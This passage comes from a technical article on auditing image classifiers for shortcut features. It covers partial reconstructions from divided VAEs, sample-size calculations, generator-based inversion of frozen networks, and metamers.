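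A program can also do the scoring. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025), a benchmark for sequential data, swaps part of the code between two examples and has a pretrained "judge" model classify the decoded results. This lets the auditor score thousands of samples, but the judge may have learned shortcuts. If it learned to classify hair colour from CelebA, it may label a woman's hair blond partly because she is a woman. The auditor would then record hair colour as constant when only gender was.

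For each half of the code, the auditor then knows how often the trait appears in samples from originals that have it and how often it appears in samples from originals that don't. A single match rate would hide the difference, because if a trait is rare, samples from originals without it will mostly match by chance.

A constant trait is evidence about the code only if it depends on the original. With that condition, there are four possible outcomes:

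| Trait constant with $z_1$ kept? | Trait constant with $z_2$ kept? | Simplest reading | Other explanations to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | $z_1$ holds the trait, so the classifier could use it | $z_1$ holds something that usually accompanies the trait |
| No | Yes | $z_2$ holds the trait, and $z_1$ shows no sign of it | $z_1$ also holds it, in a form the decoder doesn't use |
| Yes | Yes | Both halves hold the trait | Each half holds something that usually accompanies it, or the decoder draws it on everything |
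| No | No | Neither half fixes the trait alone | The decoder needs both halves, or cannot draw the trait |

The last row is easy to misread. Suppose the decoder draws glasses whenever one number from $z_1$ and one from $z_2$ add up to more than zero. Replacing either half with noise will make the glasses appear in some samples and not others, even though both halves carry information about them. The classifier could use the information in $z_1$.

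Most real traits will fall between "constant" and "varying", so their frequencies in the samples are more informative than which row of the table they fit best. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) gives numbers for a comparable table. In that benchmark, $z_1$ should hold the disease and not the confounder (an attribute that accompanies the disease in the training data), and a nearest-neighbour rule tests how well each can be predicted from each half. Because the codes have only two dimensions, the paper also plots $z_1$ directly. Where the rule predicted the confounder well, the points clustered by confounder. Such a plot needs no decoder, but it works only for attributes that are already labelled.

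### The published samples

The blue square gives the cleanest result. When Yang and colleagues kept the $z_1$ of a photograph with the square, every sample had the square, though the samples otherwise looked unlike the original. When they kept $z_2$, the samples closely resembled the original but rarely showed the square. The square therefore belongs in the first row of the table, and much of the rest of the face belongs in the second.

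Their appendix adds three more originals, so the examples cover nearly every combination: a non-blond person, a blond person with the square, and a blond person without it. Yang and colleagues report that samples with $z_1$ kept always contain the square if the original has one. They don't report how often a square appears in the samples for the blond person without one, which would show whether $z_1$ holds the square itself or just "blond". They also say that samples with $z_2$ kept may or may not contain a square, and take this as confirmation that $z_2$ doesn't carry it. This doesn't confirm it, because the square could still appear more often when the original had one.

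Yang and colleagues infer from their classifiers' accuracies that $z_1$ holds mostly the square but also some other information that helps predict hair colour. A viewer could easily miss this other information in the samples with $z_1$ kept, where the faces look like unrelated people.

In ColoredMNIST, three more originals in the appendix show the same pattern as the first, with colour in $z_1$ and the digit in $z_2$. A few samples give stronger evidence here than they do for the square. There are only two colours, so if $z_1$ held nothing about colour and the decoder produced red and green equally often, ten samples would all match the original's colour about one time in a thousand ($0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$). The samples with $z_2$ kept are harder to interpret, because colour and digit are correlated in the training data. A decoder given a 6 in $z_2$ might more often produce the colour that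 sixes usually have. To find out whether $z_2$ also holds colour, the auditor should compare samples from red sixes with samples from green sixes.

Yang and colleagues also published samples for the benchmark that joins digits to pictures of clothing. The two traits occupy separate parts of the picture, so a rater can easily cover one and score the other. In a clean separation, one half of the code would fix the digit and let the clothing change, and the other half would do the reverse. A partial separation would also be visible, for instance if a garment changed from a coat to a dress in a third of the samples.

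Another set of samples comes from a face task that pairs smiling with attractiveness. Raters can agree fairly well on whether somebody is smiling, but attractiveness is a judgement about the whole face, and the CelebA label records the annotators' opinions. If a sample looks less attractive than its original, the reason may be a change in age or make-up, or the blur that a VAE adds. I would leave "attractive" out of the table, score the visible traits that might lie behind it, and have a classifier assign the label.

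The chest X-rays, where the task is to detect pneumonia, are the hardest to read. The appendix shows samples for one test image. Those with $z_2$ kept are less diverse and look more like the original than those with $z_1$ kept, especially around the centre, where Yang and colleagues locate the true signs of pneumonia. This difference in overall resemblance doesn't identify a trait that one half holds and the other lacks, so an auditor can't learn from it what the $z_1$-classifier uses. We would also expect the greater likeness around the centre if $z_2$ simply held most of the anatomy.

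More samples might not help much, because people can't see some of the traits that networks detect in X-rays. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, discuss earlier work in which networks recognised patients' racial identity from chest X-rays, which expert radiologists apparently cannot do or at least are not trained to do. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compares a model with three radiologists, each with over ten years of experience in chest imaging. The radiologists independently judged patients' sex, age and race from 480 X-rays, without access to the records. These traits could be identified more accurately from the model's internal representation than by the radiologists. An auditor can first run a small version of this test by asking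 the raters to score the suspected trait on the original images, since raters who can't see it there can't see it in the samples either.

### How many samples an auditor needs

A short row of samples can prove little, as an example with round numbers shows. Suppose 15% of the faces in a training set are blond, close to the 14.9% in CelebA, and 90% of the blond faces have a square. Then the square's base rate is $0.15 \times 0.90 = 0.135$, or 13.5% of all faces.

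Now the auditor keeps the $z_2$ of a face with a square, replaces $z_1$ with noise, and generates ten samples. None has a square. It is tempting to treat this as a positive finding, that $z_2$ has let go of the square or even that the model suppresses it. But if $z_2$ carries no information about squares, and random values of $z_1$ produce them at the base rate, the chance of seeing none in ten is

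$$(1 - 0.135)^{10} \approx 0.23.$$

So this happens in nearly a quarter of such rows even without leakage. A row with no squares doesn't rule out leakage either. If $z_2$ leaked enough to raise the frequency of squares to 25%, the auditor would still see none in ten samples about 6% of the time ($0.75^{10} \approx 0.056$). One or two squares would be just as inconclusive, since we would expect them under either hypothesis.

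It is better to compare how often squares appear in samples generated from originals with a square and in samples generated the same way from originals without one. Comparing the count with 13.5% isn't quite right, because noise only approximates the codes of real photographs, and the decoder may draw squares more or less often than they occur in the training data. Both groups of originals should have the same hair colour, because $z_2$ holds hair colour. If the decoder tends to draw squares on blond people, comparing blond originals with non-blond ones would show a difference even if $z_2$ held nothing about squares.

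How many samples would it take to tell 25% from 13.5%? Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the standard formula for comparing two proportions $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$n = \frac{(Z_{1-\alpha/2} + Z_{1-\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of independent samples in each group. The two $Z$ values come from the normal distribution and depend on how often the auditor is willing to be wrong. With the usual choices, 95% confidence and 80% power, they are 1.960 and 0.842. The auditor then has a 5% chance of reporting a difference where there is none, and a 20% chance of missing a real difference of the assumed size. Filling in the numbers gives

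$$n = \frac{(1.960 + 0.842)^2 \times (0.1875 + 0.1168)}{(0.115)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.3043}{0.01323} \approx 181.$$

A slightly different version of the formula in *Statistical primer*, which pools the two proportions for part of the calculation, gives 184. Either way, the auditor needs about 180 samples from originals with a square and 180 from originals without one. To detect a smaller leak, from 13.5% to 19%, the auditor needs about 700 per group.

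The auditor needs far fewer samples with $z_1$ kept, because the effect there is so large. Suppose the auditor takes five originals with a square and five without, makes one sample from each, and finds squares in all of the first five samples and none of the others. If the squares had nothing to do with the originals, the chance of all five landing in the right group would be 1 in 252. (The formula above doesn't work for such small numbers. This calculation is an exact test, the kind Gan recommends.) So a handful of images can be enough to show that $z_1$ holds the square, but is too few to show that $z_2$ doesn't.

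#### Many samples from one photograph

These calculations require independent samples. A hundred samples from one photograph give a good estimate of how often that photograph's code produces a square. They are not independent evidence about squares in general, because the code may be unusual for some other reason, such as a blue background that the decoder turns into a patch.

Pseudoreplication is the mistake of treating repeated measurements of the same subject as independent data points. *Methodological issues when using face prototypes* gives the example of measuring the heights of one man and one woman six times each, which provides two independent data points for comparing men with women, not twelve. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) found the mistake in 12% of the papers in a single issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another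 36%.

The simplest remedy is to make one sample from each of 181 photographs per group. If suitable photographs are scarce, making several samples from each still helps. Suppose the correlation between two samples from the same photograph is 0.1. Ten samples from one photograph then count as $10 / (1 + 9 \times 0.1) \approx 5.3$ independent ones, so the auditor needs 35 photographs per group, or 350 samples. Each extra sample from the same photograph adds less when the correlation is higher.

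An auditor who tests twenty traits at 95% confidence should expect one false alarm even if nothing leaks. If the auditor picked a trait after looking through the images, they should test it on new originals.

### Ruling a trait out and showing that it matters

Even if the counts are good enough to show which half of the code holds a trait, what we can conclude about the classifier depends heavily on whether we claim that it uses the trait or ignores it.

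A trait that is absent from $z_1$ cannot affect the $z_1$-classifier, because $z_1$ is its only input. But absence is hard to establish. The auditor sees $z_1$ only through the decoder, and with 180 samples per group would often miss a shift of five percentage points in how often a trait appears. A coordinate that records the trait perfectly could cause a shift that small if it has little influence on the decoder. The classifier receives the coordinate directly and could still give it a large weight.

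Presence is easier to establish, but less follows from it, since a trait may be in $z_1$ only because the decoder needed it. Even knowing which coordinates the classifier relies on, and that the trait is stored in them, doesn't show that the classifier uses the trait. Glocker and colleagues explain why with two classification tasks, one for colour and one for shape. In one of their scenarios, both tasks need the same two features but combine them differently. For instance, colour might depend on the sum $x_1 + x_2$ and shape on the difference $x_1 - x_2$. A colour classifier then uses both features, which also determine shape, yet raising $x_1$ and lowering $x_2$ by the same amount changes the shape without changing the classifier's output.

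Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, used 230,697 chest X-rays to compare which patient attributes a network's representation contains with which ones classifiers use. They first tested how well a linear classifier could read each of 24 attributes from the representations of six large pretrained image networks. Then they removed the part of the representation linearly predictable from the attribute, trained a new classifier for each of ten X-ray findings, and recorded how much worse it did. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing).

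| Attribute | How well the representation encodes it (AUROC) | Average loss in detecting findings after removal (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to read but made almost no difference, while heart failure made the most difference despite being harder to read. How strongly an attribute was associated with a finding among the patients explained about half of the variation in these losses, and encoding strength predicted them poorly. If the same holds for partial reconstructions, the most striking constant trait in a set of samples may not be the one the classifier depends on most.

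The removal was incomplete, since a small neural network could still recover sex from what remained, with an AUROC of 0.97. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the test on five attributes with a nonlinear removal method, and the ranking stayed the same, with sex and race lowest. They also trained a new classifier after each removal, which is a larger limitation for an auditor. The small loss in performance after removing sex means that a classifier can do almost as well without the linear trace of it, but a classifier trained with that trace available might still have used it.

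## Auditing a classifier that has already been trained

A divided VAE lets an auditor examine only the $z_1$-classifier trained with it. If a hospital already uses a chest X-ray classifier, training a Chroma-VAE on the same X-rays produces a second classifier, which may use different features even if it is equally accurate. The second classifier may also be more prone to shortcuts than the hospital's, because a small $z_1$ favours features that take few bits to store.

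An auditor can instead freeze the deployed classifier, so that its parameters don't change, and train only a generator. The auditor picks one layer of the classifier, records its activations $h = \Phi(x)$ (the layer's outputs) for many images $x$, and trains the generator to produce images that fit a given $h$. In these partial reconstructions, $h$ takes the place of $z_1$. The auditor computes it from a real photograph, and the generator fills in the rest. If the later layers receive only $h$, a trait that $h$ does not record can't affect the prediction.

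Many different images can give nearly the same activations. The methods differ mainly in which of those images they return.

### Decoders that return an average

The simplest generator is a decoder $f$ that minimises the squared error $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - f(h)\rVert^2$ between each photograph $x$ and its reconstruction from the layer's activations $h$. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015) uses this approach. The best such decoder returns $\mathbb{E}[x \mid h]$, the average of all the images that give the activations $h$. If a layer records that somebody is wearing a hat but not its colour, and half the hats in the data are red and half are blue, the decoder makes the hat purple. If the layer has lost the hat's position, the decoder smears the hat across the picture, so blur is a sign of detail that the layer has discarded.

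This would explain why the decoder that Yang and colleagues trained on a frozen blond-hair classifier drew the blue square sharply but the faces poorly. A square that never moves or changes stays sharp even in an average over many faces. As with samples that keep $z_1$, the layer might record only "blond". Reconstructing blond faces without a square would help to rule that out.

Blur can also hide traits that the layer has kept. Nash, Kushman and Williams (2019) showed this in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* using affNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits randomly shifted, rotated and stretched on a larger canvas. One of their classifiers used global pooling, which keeps the strongest response of each feature detector and discards its location. A squared-error decoder produced a smudge from this classifier's last hidden layer because it averaged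 sharp digits over many positions. The smudge hid the digit's handwriting style and rotation, but the layer had kept both. When the researchers generated separate samples from the same activations, style and rotation stayed the same and only the position varied.

### Sampling different images from the same activations

To get separate samples, Nash and colleagues trained an *autoregressive* model, which generates an image one pixel at a time. Each pixel comes from a probability distribution that depends on the earlier pixels and on the activations:

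$$p(x \mid h) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, h)$$

Training maximises the log-probability of each real image given its own activations. A model that almost never drew red hats would give real images with red hats a low log-probability, so this objective pushes the model towards the right amount of variation. Nash and colleagues contrast this with an earlier generator whose samples were less diverse, and which needed an extra loss term with an adjustable weight to vary them at all. If an auditor looked for constant traits in that generator's samples, the choice of weight would partly determine what they found.

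They applied the method to small convolutional classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10), training a new generator for each layer. Samples from the first convolutional layer were almost indistinguishable from the originals. Variation increased sharply at the last hidden layer, especially for CIFAR-10, although the samples largely kept the originals' colour and object structure.

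The same model can be used to estimate how much information a layer retains. The average of $-\log p(x \mid h)$ over test images is an upper bound on the uncertainty about the image that remains given $h$, so a lower value means that the generator can recover more from the layer. By this measure, global pooling removed about 4.5 nats, enough information to single out one of 90 equally likely positions. In the layer-by-layer comparison, the most information was lost between the two convolutional layers, even though the samples looked almost the same. Visible variation is therefore a poor guide to how much information has been lost. Nash and colleagues suggest that people underestimate how much information fine pixel detail contains.

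The samples were fed back through the classifier to check whether they fit the activations. The table gives the distance at the last hidden layer between the original image's activations and those of three kinds of image, averaged over 500 test images per dataset.

| Dataset | Most similar training image | One random sample | Closest of ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.122 | 0.135 | 0.095 |
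| SVHN | 0.292 | 0.322 | 0.250 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.528 | 0.739 | 0.579 |

At the deep layers, a random sample fitted worse than a different real photograph did on all three datasets, although it fitted better at the convolutional layers. This is a problem for an audit because the classifier has discarded the most information at the deep layers, which the auditor most wants to examine. One remedy is to throw out samples whose activations are too far from the original's, as long as the auditor sets the threshold beforehand and reports how many samples failed.

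### Giving the discarded information its own variable

Autoregressive models of that period worked best on small images. *Making Sense of CNNs* (Rombach, Esser and Ommer, 2020) presents a method for sampling larger images that also gives the auditor an explicit variable, $v$, for everything the layer has discarded. This makes the method the closest counterpart of a divided VAE, with $h$ as the part the classifier reads and $v$ as the rest.

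They begin by training an autoencoder that is independent of the classifier. Its encoder $E$ turns an image into a code $z = E(x)$, which has 128 numbers for faces, and its decoder $D$ turns the code back into an image. They train it as a VAE, with additional losses that reward realistic detail. Because the decoder can redraw the image from the code, the code contains both the information that the classifier's layer keeps and the information that the layer discards, mixed together.

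A second network, $t$, removes the part that the layer has kept. It takes the code $z$ and the activations $h$ and outputs $v = t(z \mid h)$, which has as many numbers as $z$. For any fixed $h$ the map is invertible, so $z = t^{-1}(v \mid h)$ recovers the code exactly. To guarantee this, they build $t$ from simple blocks that split their input into two halves, $a$ and $b$, and change one half at a time:

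$$a' = a \cdot s_1(b, h) + m_1(b, h), \qquad b' = b \cdot s_2(a', h) + m_2(a', h)$$

Here $s_1$, $m_1$, $s_2$ and $m_2$ are small neural networks. Anyone who knows $a'$, $b'$ and $h$ can undo the second step by subtracting $m_2$ and dividing by $s_2$, then undo the first in the same way. The small networks don't have to be invertible themselves. For the faces, Rombach and colleagues stacked 20 such blocks.

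Training should make $v$ follow a standard bell curve whatever the activations are. If it succeeds, $v$ carries no information about $h$. Because $t$ is invertible, the change-of-variables rule gives the probability of a code given the activations, and maximising it means minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert t(E(x) \mid \Phi(x))\big\rVert^2 \;-\; \log\big|\det \nabla t(E(x) \mid \Phi(x))\big|\Big]$$

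up to a constant. The squared term pulls $v$ towards zero. On its own it would make $t$ squash every code to the same point, and the determinant, which measures how much $t$ stretches or shrinks the space around a code, prevents this by penalising shrinkage. Both the autoencoder and the classifier stay frozen while $t$ trains.

Suppose a layer records only the blue square. The codes of photographs with the same activations then differ in hair, face and background, but not in the square. The network $t$ has to spread these differences into a bell curve, and it can read the square from $h$, so $v$ doesn't have to store it.

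To generate samples, the auditor computes $h$ for a photograph, draws several random values of $v$, and decodes $D(t^{-1}(v \mid h))$ for each. Traits that $h$ fixes should stay constant and the others should vary. Each sample takes one pass through $t$, with no search for a matching image. The auditor can also keep $v$ and change $h$. Rombach and colleagues did this with a photograph of a Siamese cat that they had altered imperceptibly so that a ResNet-101 classified it as a mountain lion. They took $v$ from the original photograph and $h$ from the altered one, so any difference in the decoded image had to come from the activations. In the deeper layers, the decoded image gradually turned into a mountain lion. An auditor could use the same procedure to paste a suspected shortcut into a photograph and see at which layers it still appears.

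All of this assumes that $t$ was trained successfully. If $t$ leaves some information about the square in $v$, random values of $v$ can contradict the activations, and the square will vary even though the classifier's activations encode it. The autoencoder also limits the samples, because a trait that its 128 numbers cannot represent won't appear at any layer. Using the same autoencoder for every layer and every classifier helps with comparisons, because a difference between two layers can't come from one having a better image decoder.

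Results from deep layers show why sampling matters. Rombach and colleagues inverted the image classifier AlexNet at several depths by sampling, and compared the results with those of a decoder that returns a single image. They used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when a set of generated images looks more like a set of real ones. At the last convolutional layer, sampling scored 23.6 and the single-image decoder scored 25.2. At the class probabilities, they scored 27.4 and 352.6. When the activations contain very little information about the image, the single-image decoder produces something unlike any photograph, while a sampler still produces a plausible animal. A realistic sample is therefore no evidence that the layer recorded much.

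### Glasses, digits and textures

FaceNet is a face-recognition network that turns a photograph of a face into a list of 512 numbers, its identity embedding, and treats two photographs as showing the same person if their embeddings are close. Rombach and colleagues generated 250 samples for each of 100 photographs at several layers. The variation among the samples grew roughly exponentially with depth. Pose varied more in the deeper layers, as it should, because the network has to recognise people from any angle. But glasses remained visible in the average of the samples at every layer, including the embedding.

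Rombach and colleagues conclude that FaceNet uses glasses as a feature of identity. The samples alone are not enough to show this, although the inference is easier to justify for FaceNet because its last layer is also its output. If glasses affect the embedding, they will usually affect the distance between two faces. The team also tested this by changing one trait of a face at a time and measuring how far the embedding moved. Glasses and gender moved it more than hair colour, beard, age or smiling did. This suggests that FaceNet may fail to recognise people after they put on glasses. The result for gender is less clear because changing it also changed hair length in their examples, so FaceNet may have been responding partly to hair.

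To change single traits, they used another invertible network, which rearranges the autoencoder's code into groups of numbers that each stand for one trait. It learns the groups from pairs of images that share a trait, such as two smiling people. The groups also make it possible to put a number on how far a layer fixes a trait. With $e_i$ for the group that represents trait $i$, the measure is

$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\left[\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{x}\; e_i\big(t^{-1}(v \mid \Phi(x))\big)}{\mathrm{Var}_{x,\,v'}\; e_i\big(t^{-1}(v' \mid \Phi(x))\big)}\right]$$

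The numerator is the variation in the trait when only the activations change, and the denominator is the variation when $v$ changes too. This ratio was measured on a SqueezeNet network as it learned to classify digits with randomly coloured foregrounds and backgrounds. After 4,000 training steps, the chosen layer accounted for 2.6% of the variation in the digit and 38.4% of the variation in background colour. After 36,000 steps, the figures were 36.1% and 2.8%.

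So the network learned to discard colour before its final layer, though it could have kept colour there and ignored it. The colours in this experiment had no connection with the digits, so the experiment doesn't show how the network would treat a shortcut. At 36,000 steps the digit was essentially constant in the samples, yet the measure was only 36%, so a layer can determine a trait even when the measure is far below 100%.

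Rombach and colleagues then used samples to test the existing hypothesis that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, recognise objects mainly by texture. They compared two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ordinary ImageNet and the other on a stylised version in which the pictures' usual textures no longer reveal the class. For both networks, they sampled from the activations just before the final classification step.

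Samples generated from the ordinary network's activations for a patch of pure texture consistently showed whole objects of the corresponding class. For images with their original shapes but different textures, the samples were unrecognisable. The network trained on stylised images kept the shape, and its activations for a sketch could even be used to generate a realistic picture of the object.

This experiment is more informative than looking for constant traits in samples from natural photographs. In a natural photograph of an elephant, shape and texture point to the same class, so we can't tell from samples that show an elephant whether the activations came from its shape or its texture. Here the researchers separated the two in the input. However, their generator comes from BigGAN, a model that generates images from class labels, and they trained $t$ on BigGAN's synthetic pictures. Such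 a generator tends to produce a complete object of some class whatever the activations contain, so the contrast between the two networks is better evidence than the realism of any sample.

### Detailed images from the logits

A classifier's final layer gives one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts these into probabilities. Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, showed that the logits of ImageNet classifiers contain much more information about an image than its class. They trained a generator to turn the logits and some random numbers into a $64 \times 64$ image. A second network, the discriminator, scored the image on whether it looked real and whether it matched the logits.

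The reconstructions preserved colours, textures and much of the background, so at a glance one might mistake them for the originals. They did not preserve which way the object faced (left or right), its exact position, or the number of objects. Teterwak and colleagues suggest that the classifiers had lost orientation and position because their training included mirrored and shifted copies of the images.

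How much of the original image survived in the reconstructions depended on how the classifier was trained. Four people compared reconstructions of 64 images from a standard ResNet-152 and from an adversarially trained one, which had learned to resist tiny alterations designed to fool it. They judged the reconstruction from the adversarially trained network to be closer to the original 76.5% of the time. An auditor may therefore see more traits stay constant across reconstructions when a classifier is harder to fool.

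It would be a mistake to conclude that the classifiers *use* all this detail, and one of their own experiments shows why. They added the same constant $c$ to every logit before generating an image. This can't change the predicted probabilities, since

$$\frac{e^{h_i + c}}{\sum_j e^{h_j + c}} = \frac{e^{c}\,e^{h_i}}{e^{c}\sum_j e^{h_j}} = \frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_j e^{h_j}}$$

But for the adversarially trained network, it changed the picture's contrast and sharpness. Brightening real photographs shifted the logits in a corresponding way, so the effect didn't come only from the generator. The logits encode brightness partly in their common level, which doesn't affect the prediction. An auditor who kept the logits fixed would find brightness constant and might report that the classifier depends on it. That would be true if brightness also changes the differences between the logits, but the samples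 can't show whether it does.

The same applies to backgrounds and textures. A thousand logits can hold a lot of detail, while choosing a class requires only knowing which logit is largest. The logits held similarly rich detail for photographs that the network misclassified. Teterwak and colleagues infer from this that the network had represented those images well but had drawn the boundaries between classes in the wrong place.

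The reconstructions were less faithful to the classifier than they looked. When the researchers passed reconstructions of correctly classified originals back through each network, the adversarially trained one assigned the original class only 54% of the time and the standard one 49%. A perfect generator would have scored 100%, because it received the numbers that determine the class.

### Diffusion models and how well their images fit

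Most recent work uses diffusion models, which generate large, realistic images. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, trained one to generate images from the activations of a frozen network. Their method, RCDM, needs no labels. They treat traits common to all the samples as encoded by the network and traits that vary greatly as discarded. By that rule, networks trained to classify kept less information about backgrounds and style than networks trained without labels. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) applies RCDM with the same rule and describes whatever varies as "not contained in the representations". That claim is too strong, because a generator may fail to use information that the representations contain.

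Bordes and colleagues checked the fit by encoding each sample and ranking 50,000 real images by how similar their activations were to the sample's. For one network, the right original came first almost every time, with an average rank of 1.00. Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, measured the distance itself on a ResNet-50 and judged RCDM much less favourably. The average squared distance from the original's activations was 277 for RCDM's samples, compared with 71 for the most similar real image in the dataset.

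The two groups tested different networks, but both results could be right for the same network. A sample can be far from every real image and still be closer to its own original than to any other. Ranking shows that the sample contains enough information to identify the original, but an auditor needs to know whether the classifier would respond to the sample and the original in the same way.

Shirahama and colleagues reduced the squared distance to 8.6 with a method that needs no new training. They take an existing diffusion model and, at each step of removing noise, estimate the finished image, compute its activations, and adjust the step to bring them closer to the target. This is close to searching for an image that produces the same activations as the original. Each image takes about two and a half hours on one graphics card, so generating the 181 samples per group needed to detect a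 moderate leak would take over five weeks for two groups. A close fit also didn't guarantee a good picture. When three students rated the images, 17% of their ratings for ResNet-50 were "unrecognisable".

Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) designed *FeatInv* to be fast, and generated 10,000 samples in about 12 hours. They kept a pretrained diffusion model frozen and trained an additional network to steer it with the classifier's activations. This training took 45 to 60 hours on two graphics cards for each classifier. They used the last *feature map*, a grid that records which features the classifier has detected in each region of the image. For comparison, they also trained generators on the pooled version, which averages the grid into one list of numbers. The table shows how similar the samples' feature maps were to the originals' (1 is a perfect match), how often the classifier's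 top prediction was the same, and the FID.

| Classifier | Activations used | Cosine similarity | Same top prediction | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Full map | 0.40 | 63% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Pooled | 0.09 | 22% | 26.4 |
| ConvNeXt | Full map | 0.61 | 76% | 7.1 |
| ConvNeXt | Pooled | 0.18 | 18% | 31.0 |
| SwinV2 | Full map | 0.57 | 81% | 11.6 |
| SwinV2 | Pooled | 0.14 | 23% | 36.2 |

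ConvNeXt and SwinV2 are newer classifiers than ResNet-50, and their samples matched the originals more closely in colour and fine detail as well.

Agreement on the top prediction is a limited test, because a generator can pass it by drawing a typical member of the class without reproducing whatever this particular classifier relied on. In an appendix, Neukirch and colleagues had the diffusion model draw each class from a text description alone. ResNet-50 assigned 68% of these images to the intended class, more than the 63% for samples made from its own activations. Samples made from one classifier's activations also did well on the others. For example, SwinV2 agreed with the original prediction on 80% of the samples made for ConvNeXt, while ConvNeXt itself agreed on 76%. Neukirch and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but for an audit it is a reason for caution. It would be more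 informative to report the distance between activations next to the distance for the most similar real photograph, as Nash and colleagues and Shirahama and colleagues do.

Three papers from 2026 extend these methods, but such checks are still needed. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* turns a photograph and its activations into a noise code, then decodes the same noise with edited activations. The noise plays the role of $v$ in Rombach and colleagues' method. *Generation as Reverse Encoding* works backwards through a frozen network in stages, generating each earlier layer's activations from the later layer's, and converts them to pixels only at a shallow layer that still has the detail. *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* uses a decoder that reconstructs images accurately from the frozen network DINOv2, but notes that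 colours may be distorted in images unlike the training data. If the suspected shortcut is a colour, the auditor should check for that distortion before interpreting any change.

### Choosing the layer

An auditor can show that a classifier ignores a trait by finding just one layer where the trait is missing, provided that all information has to pass through that layer. In a ResNet, skip connections carry activations around groups of layers, so a trait that is missing inside a group may still reach later layers through the skip connection. The auditor should therefore use the output at the end of a group, where the two paths have rejoined.

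Early layers keep nearly everything, so finding a trait there is weak evidence that the classifier uses it. The best place to start is usually the input to the final classification step, because the classifier has finished extracting features by then and the logits are just a weighted sum of these activations. The logits are closer to the prediction, but a classifier with two classes has only one or two of them, so almost the whole picture would come from the generator.

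ResNet-50 averages its last feature map over all positions before the final weighted sum, so swapping the contents of two positions in the map doesn't change the prediction. However, a generator that receives the full map could draw the object somewhere else after the swap. A constant position in samples from the full map therefore doesn't show whether the prediction depends on position. The pooled activations are better for this question, even though Neukirch and colleagues got poor samples from them. Shirahama and colleagues got close matches from ResNet-50's pooled activations, so the generator seems to have caused the poor samples.

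The layer must also be one the deployed system uses. Networks trained without labels often have an extra part at the end, the projector, that engineers remove before using the network for classification. Bordes and colleagues found that activations after the projector kept only global information about the image, while those before it kept much more, including traits the network was trained to ignore. An auditor who sampled after the projector could therefore conclude that a classifier doesn't use the background, even though that information is available to it.

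When a trait is present at the chosen layer, repeating the procedure at other depths shows where, if anywhere, the classifier drops it. Inverting an untrained copy of the network also helps. If a trait is equally constant in samples from the untrained copy, it may be there only because the architecture passes it along. Before training, for example, SqueezeNet's activations mostly recorded background colour, because background pixels make up most of the image.

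## Constructing different images that the classifier treats as the same

A generator trained on a classifier's activations produces images whose activations only roughly match the original's, so the classifier may respond to a difference between a sample and its original. A stricter test is to find two images with exactly the same activations at some layer. If all information passes through that layer, the classifier computes the same output for both images, however different they look.

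Researchers call such images *metamers*. The word comes from work on human perception, where two lights can contain different wavelengths and still look the same colour. *MAME*, a paper on exploring metamers with human feedback, defines them as physically different stimuli that a given system processes as equivalent. In an audit, the system is the classifier up to the chosen layer.

### Running a classifier backwards

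In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a classifier whose metamers can be found with a single calculation. An ordinary classifier loses information from layer to layer, so one cannot simply work back from its logits to an image. Their network loses no information until the last step. Its blocks change one half of their input at a time, much like the invertible blocks of Rombach and colleagues. It also only rearranges the numbers where an ordinary network would average neighbouring positions to shrink the image.

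The final code therefore has as many numbers as the image. One group, $z_1$, consists of the logits, one per class. The rest, $z_2$, plays no part in the classification. To make a metamer, Jacobsen and colleagues take $z_1$ from an image $a$ and $z_2$ from an image $b$, and run the network $F$ backwards:

$$\tilde{x} = F^{-1}\big(z_1(a),\, z_2(b)\big)$$

This is a partial reconstruction that uses a donor photograph but no learned decoder, which might ignore part of the code or add its own details. Feeding $\tilde{x}$ back into the network gives exactly the same logits as $a$.

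The invertible design reduced accuracy only slightly. The network's top prediction was wrong for 29.5% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18, 28.7% for VGG-19 and 24.7% for ResNet-50.

The metamers look like $b$, sometimes with coloured blotches, but have the same 1,000 logits as $a$. Jacobsen and colleagues could combine the content of almost any photograph with the logits of any other. This is less surprising given that a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so 1,000 logits would leave 149,528 for $z_2$.

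To check that invertible networks are not a special case, they repeated the experiment on an ordinary ResNet-152. They recorded the logits of one image, then used gradient descent to adjust the pixels of other images until their logits approximately matched the recorded ones. This also worked, but it took 3,000 steps instead of the one backward pass an invertible network needs.

#### What the unused numbers contain

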